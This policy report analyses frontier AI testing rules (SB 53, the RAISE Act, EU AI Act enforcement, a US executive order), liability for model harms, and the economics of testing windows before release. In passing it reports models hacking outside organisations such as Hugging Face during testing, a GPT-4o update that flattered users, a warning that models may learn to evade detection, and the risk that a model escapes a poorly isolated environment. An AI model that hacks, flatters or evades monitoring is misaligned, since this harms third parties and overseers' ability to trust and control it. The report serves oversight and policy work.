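California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main requirements apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

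The law doesn't specify a test or pass mark, so a developer can comply by honestly reporting a weak test. It also doesn't require developers to publish the prompts and code that another team would need to reproduce the results. But it makes a company's own promises enforceable. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI disagreed and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Only the state's attorney general can seek a fine, so the group could publicise its complaint but not take it to court. The dispute also shows that the law rewards vague frameworks, because it is harder to catch a company breaking one. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

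Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without physically hurting anyone, so that part of the definition probably did not cover the attack.

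New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows SB 53, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The version that lawmakers passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul and the legislature agreed to drop that ban, which would have let a court judge the release itself as well as what the company published about it.

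### Testing in the European Union

*Article 55* of the EU's AI Act, as published by activeMind.legal, requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that developers should do this testing particularly before a model first goes on the market, and that it can be internal or external.

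Few standard protocols exist yet, so most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Under Article 55, a company that does not follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

The Code sets much stricter standards than SB 53 for the quality of evidence. An evaluation should be reproducible and have both internal validity (a fault in the test did not produce the result) and external validity (the result holds outside the test). Evaluators should also have suitable access, enough computing, and enough time, with 20 working days as a guide. SecureBio had 15 working days from its first access to GPT-6.2 Astra to its final report.

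Developers should also bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while experts are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help train more.

A signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, or up to 15 working days later if it supplies an interim report. The public gets a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the Act protects trade secrets in what the regulator receives. In California, the public sees the report, but no official has to check the tests behind it. A better system than either would give the regulator the full evidence and have it publish its opinion.

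### Europe's first investigations

Developers of these models have had duties under EU law since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines, as Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), a later amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. Enforcement against model developers still went ahead.

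The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (quoted in full in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

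In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the models that had hacked outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The Commission later asked how many incidents had occurred, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

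The European Commission may open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On the record, the Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had announced no formal case or fine against either company.

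Such a case would face a serious legal objection. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. But Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", a requirement that would mean very little if everything before launch were exempt. One way to reconcile the two is to apply the duty to any company that already sells a systemic-risk model and is developing its successor. A court might find that this stretches the definition too far, in which case the law would not cover the period when OpenAI's models did the most damage, and lawmakers would need to amend it.

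The regulator also has limited capacity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the AI Office's evaluation unit just before enforcement began. An open letter summarised by Uuk criticises the Act for making its most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to verify claims about computing and test results. A small unit can do some of this by rerunning a random sample of a developer's tests, but it could not examine every new model in depth.

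### Thirty days for the American government

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers of the most advanced models to let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

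The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing how capable models are. The National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can decline to take part, and the order forbids agencies to require a licence or clearance before release. If the government learns of a danger, it can warn the company, but the order gives it no power to stop the release. Even so, the order was a marked change for an administration that began by cancelling its predecessor's AI rules (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

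By September the framework for these reviews existed but was not public. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups, including some that seldom agree, such as Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish it. In their letter, they argued that a government with first access to powerful models owes the public an explanation of its standards and procedures. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

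There are good reasons to keep part of the framework secret. A test of whether a model can break into military networks may reveal how those networks work, and published questions could end up in training data. Attackers who knew the exact threshold might also learn which abilities the government considers hardest to defend against. The groups accepted that some parts might have to stay secret.

That case justifies keeping the test questions secret, and perhaps the thresholds, but hardly the procedure. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review takes, who signs the result or how a company can contest it. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA treats companies equally. Londoño, the Cato Institute analyst, feared that the government could "weaponize" its discretion against companies it is in conflict with, such as Anthropic (O'Brien). The government could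 publish the procedure and give the classified parts to the congressional intelligence committees, which already oversee secret programmes.

### Permission before release

Neither the EU nor the United States requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a frontier model. China comes closer, having required security assessments and registration since August 2023 for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. In practice, companies there get official approval before a public launch. Those checks have focused mainly on the content a service might produce, including political content, so they are a poor guide to how a licence based on dangerous capabilities would work.

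The best argument for a licence is that a developer can't take back weights it has published, so a check before release is worth much more than a fine or a recall afterwards. The main difficulty is that a regulator needs a standard for refusing applications, and researchers have not agreed on one. Without one, it would either approve nearly everything or rely on the judgement of a few officials, who might favour companies they already know.

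A licence would avoid much of this if it applied only to the public release of weights for models that had crossed a serious capability threshold. A mistaken release of weights cannot be undone, and a hosted version could still serve most users in the meantime.

### Proposals for America

Several proposals would go beyond the June order, though none was binding law at the date shown.

| Proposal | What it would add | Status |
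|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Public reports and twice-yearly audits by licensed auditors | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluators embedded in AI companies | House proposal with OpenAI's support, September 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis's standards body | A US-led body to test models before release | Under discussion by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, September 2026 |
| California's audit plans | Mandatory audits by AI evaluators | Still a goal, October 2026 |

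The most detailed proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), by a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives. It copies much of SB 53 but adds a daily penalty of up to $1 million while a violation continues, so a 90-day violation could cost up to $90 million. Any loss of control of a model would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody got hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified.

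Large developers would have to give auditors unredacted records and access to staff. A named lead auditor would sign each report and certify that it omits nothing important. The auditors would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, a standard that leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Their reports would go to a federal centre, and the public could not obtain them under freedom of information law. The public would see only periodic summaries of findings from many audits.

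The draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would spare rules that apply at or after release, so it might end SB 53's rules on internal use but keep its duty to publish a report at launch. The audits would have to begin within a year of enactment, but all these provisions, including the ban on state laws, would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Companies might face only about two years of audits. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

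Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed his AI oversight body in July and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA has power because brokers generally have to join it to do business with the public, it can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. An AI body without that legal support would resemble the voluntary White House accord. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers also need measurement standards and a rule that companies must fix the problems testers find.

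California's plans are at an earlier stage. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers were still learning what AI evaluators do. Lawmakers should decide who may evaluate a model before they require evaluation.

### Suing after harm

Suppose a developer's tests show that its chatbot gives a dangerously wrong insulin dose in 2% of conversations about diabetes. The developer releases the chatbot without a fix or a warning. A user follows its advice, takes ten times the right dose and spends a week in hospital.

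To win a negligence claim, someone injured by a model's wrong answer has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care, that this caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss the law compensates. American judges sometimes assess reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose people ask the model 500,000 questions like hers a year and 10,000 of the answers are wrong. If one in 500 of those wrong answers puts someone in hospital at a cost of $40,000, the expected harm is $800,000 a year. A $200,000 filter that stops most of the wrong answers would then cost less than the harm it prevents.

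The developer's test results are a plaintiff's best evidence, so companies might be tempted to test less. Negligence law partly prevents this, because a court can also ask what a reasonable developer would have tested. Wrong advice about insulin is an obvious risk for a chatbot that answers medical questions, so failing to test for it would look careless.

Product liability focuses on the product instead of the developer's conduct. In many American states she would argue that a safer design was feasible, such as one with the filter, or that the developer should have warned her. The developer might reply that a chatbot is a service, or that its words are protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI proceed in a case about a teenager's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on the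 question.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software and AI as products, and applies to those put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured user has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. A court can also presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, which could make breaches of the AI Act expensive in private lawsuits.

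Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but companies cannot claim for lost profits. A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that defence would fail here because the developer found the problem itself. Models already on the market, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, generally stay under the old rules unless their developers change them substantially.

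### Lawsuits about testing before release

Some plaintiffs challenge how a company tested its model. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, claiming negligence and defective design. They alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into about a week to launch before a Google product. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. Seven more lawsuits in November 2025 made similar accusations about GPT-4o.

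To win on negligence, the parents have to show, in addition to a rushed test, that adequate testing would probably have revealed the danger, that OpenAI would or should then have changed the product, and that the change would probably have prevented the death. Each of these further points is hard to prove, but the lawsuit can force OpenAI to hand over internal records that no system card contains. A settlement could keep those records private, and then other families and developers would learn little from the case.

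Lawsuits are also badly suited to the largest risks. A model that helped cause a catastrophe could do far more harm than its developer could pay for, so the threat of being sued would deter the developer too little. Someone harmed by a hacker may never learn which model the hacker used. Liability works best for harms like the insulin overdose, where the victim knows which product she used and can show the answer she got.

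### Whether a government test should protect the developer

As governments test more models, companies may argue that they should answer for less:

1. A government body tested the model before release and raised no objection.
2. The body was competent and had no financial interest in the launch.
3. A company that relies on a competent, independent test has acted reasonably.
4. So the government, and not the company, should answer for later harm.

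The argument has some force. Governments know things about weapons and attackers that companies do not, and a company that could lose in court no matter what it did would have less reason to volunteer for tests.

But the case for moving responsibility to the government depends on its test covering the harm. An American national security review provides almost no evidence about whether a model gives correct insulin doses. Even for hacking, the developer chooses which version to submit, knows more about its training and can change the model after the review. The government can't refuse a release under the June order, so the lack of an objection doesn't mean it approved the model. Suing the American government for a poor test would also be very difficult, because the law protects many official decisions that involve policy judgement, so injured people might have nobody to hold to account if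 responsibility moved to the government.

American medical law suggests a better rule. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a musician who had lost an arm keep her damages from a drug maker, even though the federal regulator had approved the drug's warning label, because the company remained responsible for the label and could have strengthened it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court blocked many claims about a heart catheter because Congress had barred states from adding to the requirements for devices that pass the regulator's most thorough review.

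A short, voluntary review of an AI model is much less rigorous than drug approval. A court should therefore accept a good result as evidence of care, but still ask what the company knew and did afterwards. Responsibility should shift away from the company only where the government ordered a specific design and that design caused the harm. The Great American AI Act draft similarly preserves ordinary state claims against developers. But it gives licensed auditors near-complete immunity, allowing victims to sue them only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

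### When a customer adapts the model

Suppose the insulin advice came from a health app whose maker had bought access to the model and trained it further on medical conversations. If that training introduced the error, the app maker should answer for it. If the error was already in the model, both companies may be responsible, because the developer supplied a faulty component and the app maker sold it for medical use without checking it. The EU directive lets the user claim full compensation from either company, and the two can divide the cost. The directive also treats a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer.

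The AI Act, by contrast, leaves most of the duties to evaluate a model with its original developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a customer generally takes on a model developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and few customers come near that. The app maker has duties for the finished product, but the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, do not apply until August 2028. App makers can't test for weaknesses they haven't been told about, so it is useful that customers can report a developer with inadequate documentation through one of the AI Office's new complaint channels.

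Responsibility is harder to divide when a model's weights are public. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that providers of free open-source models are exempt from some of the EU's documentation duties, but lists no exemption from evaluating systemic risks. The Product Liability Directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption protects a volunteer, but probably not a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services.

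A developer should not have to answer for everything strangers do with its weights. But it can foresee that some of them will remove the safeguards, and if it publishes the weights without testing for that, blaming them is a weak excuse. A stranger may also be anonymous or have no money, which leaves the developer as the only party an injured person can realistically sue.

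## Testing against the pace of release

In the weeks before a launch, the developer decides how long to test, often with the release date already fixed. A court can hold the developer liable for careless testing only long after the launch.

### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the framework's tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and the tests took one week.

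A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach. The team had rehearsed and arranged for human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. But the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

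Testing extended beyond that week. OpenAI reports in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that red teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, had snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before launch. Testing early snapshots can reveal weaknesses that remain in the final model, but it can't establish what that model can do.

### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for tests that had once taken months. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces the article, which drew on eight people familiar with the company's testing. Some testers had less than a week with the forthcoming o3 model. GPT-4's testers had been given six months, and one of them said some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing.

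OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process faster and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The reply has some merit, because a team that already has a benchmark and a harness can run them on a new model in days. When OpenAI raised some of GPT-6 Astra's published scores around its launch, two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that a company can rerun evaluations under different conditions "in a very tight timeframe". But automation helps much less with designing a new test or interpreting a strange result, and GPT-4's testers may have needed their two months for that work.

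The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI often tested checkpoints, earlier versions of a model that it went on to improve. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. That may have been true in 2025, but it isn't safe to assume, because OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals considerably after SecureBio tested the first version.

A third criticism was that OpenAI had promised to give models extra training in dangerous subjects and test the result, but had done so only with an older model. The Decoder noted that the safety report for o3-mini described one such test of GPT-4o and gave no results for newer models. OpenAI later did this training and testing for gpt-oss, a model with public weights, and says that outsiders spent several weeks reviewing its methods and results. The company was therefore able to make time for this work before a release it could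 not reverse.

### How long outsiders get

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing windows that companies and evaluators had disclosed up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and the blogger spot-checked it, so the list needs some caution, but most entries quote a system card or an evaluator's report. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, give the same figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Mythos 5.1, the figure comes from METR (2026).

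| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks (15 days, according to OpenAI) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |
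| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 15 working days |

Testing windows shortened most between GPT-4 and early 2025. Their length has since varied without a clear trend, although many companies and evaluators never disclose theirs. Even the longest windows disclosed since then are shorter than the 20 working days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests.

Evaluators can also get less testing done in a window than its length implies. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators often share a single connection with a usage limit, which they reach before they can run large tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators put up with such conditions because companies provide access voluntarily and evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

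Short testing windows limit what evaluators can conclude and make them depend more on the company they are checking. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. METR assessed Mythos 5.1 but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and supplemented this with its own tests.

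Releases meanwhile come quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, at intervals of 84 and 69 days. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page dates OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 9 July. GPT-6 Astra followed 56 days later and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after that. Twenty working days, or four weeks, is between a third and a half of each of these intervals.

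### The case for waiting

The argument for holding a release until the tests are done has four premises:

1. Longer testing finds flaws that users would otherwise meet.
2. Some of those flaws would cause costly or irreversible harm.
3. Delay costs less than that harm.
4. Waiting does not simply hand the market to a less careful rival.
5. So the developer should wait.

The best evidence that longer testing finds more comes from GPT-4, whose testers found things after two months that a one-week test would have missed. But extra time helps only if testers can do something new with it. OpenAI had no test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in 2025, so another month of the same tests would probably have changed nothing. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, and could not find one. To find a limit with tests alone,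 METR would have needed more hard tasks, which take time and money to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking benchmark would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

Another objection is that developers learn some things only when people use a model. OpenAI built a model to work alone for very long periods, and during limited internal use it saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI took this as support for iterative deployment, meaning gradual release with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. No fixed set of tests can catch everything, but a small, monitored group inside the company found this problem, so the case supports a longer internal trial at least as strongly as an earlier launch.

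The harm from a missed flaw depends on the flaw and the form of release. OpenAI could withdraw an update that made its model flatter users within days of releasing it, but nobody can recall published weights or a pathogen. Most flaws are probably easy to fix, so a long delay to look for them would be wasteful. Delaying the public launch also doesn't stop a misaligned model inside the company from doing damage, and testing a dangerous model for longer in a badly isolated environment gives it more chances to escape.

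Delaying a model's release by a week postpones most of its benefits by a week and cancels few of them. People who favour speed often point to everything a new model could do, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 helped to solve two open problems in the physics of black holes during its testing. But people still have the previous model during a delay, so the public loses the difference between the two models for that time. That difference may be small for someone drafting emails, but large for a patient waiting for a drug or a bank that needs to find its security flaws before criminals do.

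The premise about rivals is the hardest to judge, partly because a company that wants to launch has a reason to think badly of its competitors. After OpenAI's pause over GPT-6 Astra, it released the model two days after Anthropic launched Fable 5.1. OpenAI may have lost some customers to Anthropic, but Anthropic is hardly a company that ignores safety, and OpenAI released another model by November. When companies launch models every two or three months, one that waits a week can usually catch up.

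The worry is more serious when a competitor barely tests at all. Craig McDonogh, an AI governance adviser, raises it about the US government's voluntary 30-day reviews. According to PPC Land, he argues that companies that already test carefully will take part, while those that do not will decline and face no consequences. Only the careful companies are then delayed, and the public gets little extra safety.

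### What another week is worth

An invented example makes the trade-off easier to see. A developer has finished its planned tests and could spend one more week looking for a serious flaw. There is a 2% chance that the model has such a flaw, which would cause $10 billion of harm after release. If the flaw exists, the extra week has a 25% chance of finding it, and the developer could then fix it cheaply. The expected benefit of the week is

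0.25 × 0.02 × $10 billion = $50 million.

The week would cost the developer $20 million in lost profit. Society as a whole should wait, because the week is worth $50 million in avoided harm. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest, the week is worth only $5 million to the developer, so it launches. Its managers could make this choice without being reckless or misjudging any of the probabilities.

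Changing one assumption at a time gives different answers.

| Assumption | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| As above | Gains $50m, loses $20m: wait | Gains $5m, loses $20m: launch |
| The developer also loses $40m in profit to an equally safe rival | Gains $50m, loses $20m: wait | Gains $5m, loses $60m: launch |
| The same, but the rival's product adds $40m of expected harm | Gains $50m, loses $60m: launch | Gains $5m, loses $60m: launch |
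| The developer has to pay for half of the harm | Gains $50m, loses $20m: wait | Gains $25m, loses $20m: wait |
| Users lose $40m of benefits during the delay | Gains $50m, loses $60m: launch | Gains $5m, loses $20m: launch |

Profit that moves to an equally safe rival is a loss to the developer but not to society, because the rival gains it. Competition therefore changes what society should want only if the rival is more dangerous, but it makes liability much less effective. Without competition, the developer would wait if it had to pay for more than 40% of the harm, but if waiting meant losing $60 million to a rival, it would launch even if it had to pay for all of the harm.

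Bankruptcy also limits how much a developer can be made to pay. If the developer could pay at most $3 billion before going bankrupt, the week would be worth at most $15 million to it, and it would launch without waiting, however strict the liability law was.

The same calculation can be used to decide when to stop testing. Each week of testing that reveals nothing makes the flaw less likely to exist, so the next week is worth less: about $38 million for the second week, $28 million for the third, $21 million for the fourth and $16 million for the fifth. On these figures, society would benefit from four weeks of extra testing and no more. The match with the Code's 20 working days is a coincidence that results from the invented numbers.

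Nobody knows the real numbers, and the answer depends on them. If the chance of a flaw were 0.5%, the first week of testing would be worth $12.5 million, and launching without it would be better even for society. People who disagree about whether to delay a model often disagree about that chance. Even if they agreed on it, the developer would have too little reason to wait whenever a week's delay costs it more than $5 million and costs society less than $50 million.

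### What the frameworks say about competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both take competitors into account in their safety frameworks. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's. In May 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would keep using the framework, though the rewrite it announced in August could change this clause.

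According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation had led it to drop its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

OpenAI keeps its requirements unless a competitor's behaviour gives it a reason to relax them, while Anthropic makes no general promise to pause and commits to delay only in some competitive situations. OpenAI's default is stronger, and if it keeps its promise to announce any change, outsiders would at least know that standards had fallen. Anthropic is more candid about what a company under pressure is likely to do. A promise to pause could be worse than none if the company would abandon it when it mattered, because governments might rely on it.

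OpenAI's clause has a reasonable argument behind it, because its safeguards prevent less harm if attackers can already get the same help from another company's model. In the invented example, if a competitor's release had already made 80% of the harm unavoidable, another week of testing would be worth only $10 million, and society should accept the launch. But every company can make this argument by pointing to the one that released before it. OpenAI also judges for itself whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable and sets its minimum relative to that competitor, so one careless release could lower the standard for both.

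### Five ways to ease the pressure

| Remedy | Main cost | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Slower sales, and an advantage for whoever gets early access | The company that chooses it |
| Testing during training | Staff time, and more people with access to secrets | Companies that invite evaluators |
| Fixed minimum window | Up to four weeks per release, even when the risk is low | Whoever accepts the rule, or everyone if it is law |
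| Shared standards | Slow negotiations, and a risk that the weakest member sets the level | Members |
| Coordinated slowdown | Later benefits from every new model | Companies and countries that join |

Staged release is the easiest to adopt because a developer earns something while it keeps testing. In the invented example, giving the model to trusted customers first would reduce both the week's $20 million cost and the harm from an undiscovered flaw. OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o works similarly and deserves more use than it seems to get. If a tested model is ready to launch on the announced date, the developer doesn't have to cancel the launch when it finds a problem in the newer one, so executives have less reason to hope that the tests find nothing. Neither measure helps if a less careful competitor is taking the developer's customers.

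Testing during training gives evaluators more time without delaying the launch. METR (2026) recorded its observations about Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before release, and judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks a computer can check. Early testing can also answer questions that testing the finished model cannot. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that if future models misbehave much less, they may only have learned to evade detection, and that nobody can rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems.

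Testing a model before it is final has its own drawbacks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, so evaluators still need some time with the final version. Charnock and colleagues add that longer evaluations take up employees' time and could disrupt release schedules. Most importantly, the developer still controls access. Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI is meant to cover training, evaluations and internal use. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

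A fixed minimum window would protect evaluators from three-day tests. If it covered all competing developers, it would cost them about the same, which removes the $40 million loss to a rival in the example. But a minor update needs less testing than a model with new abilities, so requiring the same window for both would be wasteful. The rule would also have to specify what access evaluators get, or a company could comply by giving them 20 days with a usage limit they exhaust in two. A better rule would set a longer window for models that may cross a capability threshold, guarantee evaluators enough computing, and reserve at least a week for testing the version intended for launch.

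Shared standards could settle such details for many companies at once, perhaps through the joint body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed. Rubio-Licht reports that in September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release. Competitors have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, delay a launch and learn each other's methods, so a neutral body would have to check their findings. A company under enough pressure could still ignore the result if there were no penalty for releasing a model that fails.

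A coordinated slowdown goes furthest toward making it worthwhile for a developer to wait. In September, Dario Amodei called for companies to pace development at the frontier, with embedded evaluators so that outsiders could verify that companies kept their promises. An agreement to wait would remove the fear of losing customers to another member, but the developer in the invented example launches even without a rival, so that alone would not be enough. If every company waited, though, customers would have nothing newer to switch to and would mostly keep paying for existing models. A week's delay might then cost the developer less than the $5 million the week is worth to it, in which case it would wait.

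An agreement between competitors to delay their products could break competition law unless governments approved it, and it would be hard to tell whether a member was secretly training a better model. Developers outside the agreement would gain ground each week, and McDonogh expects that Chinese companies would never submit models even to an American review. The public would also lose more from a slowdown than from one company's delay, because no competitor would be offering a better model. Until companies can verify each other's compliance, a minimum testing window for the most dangerous models is easier to defend, since an evaluator can confirm when it received the model and when the public did.
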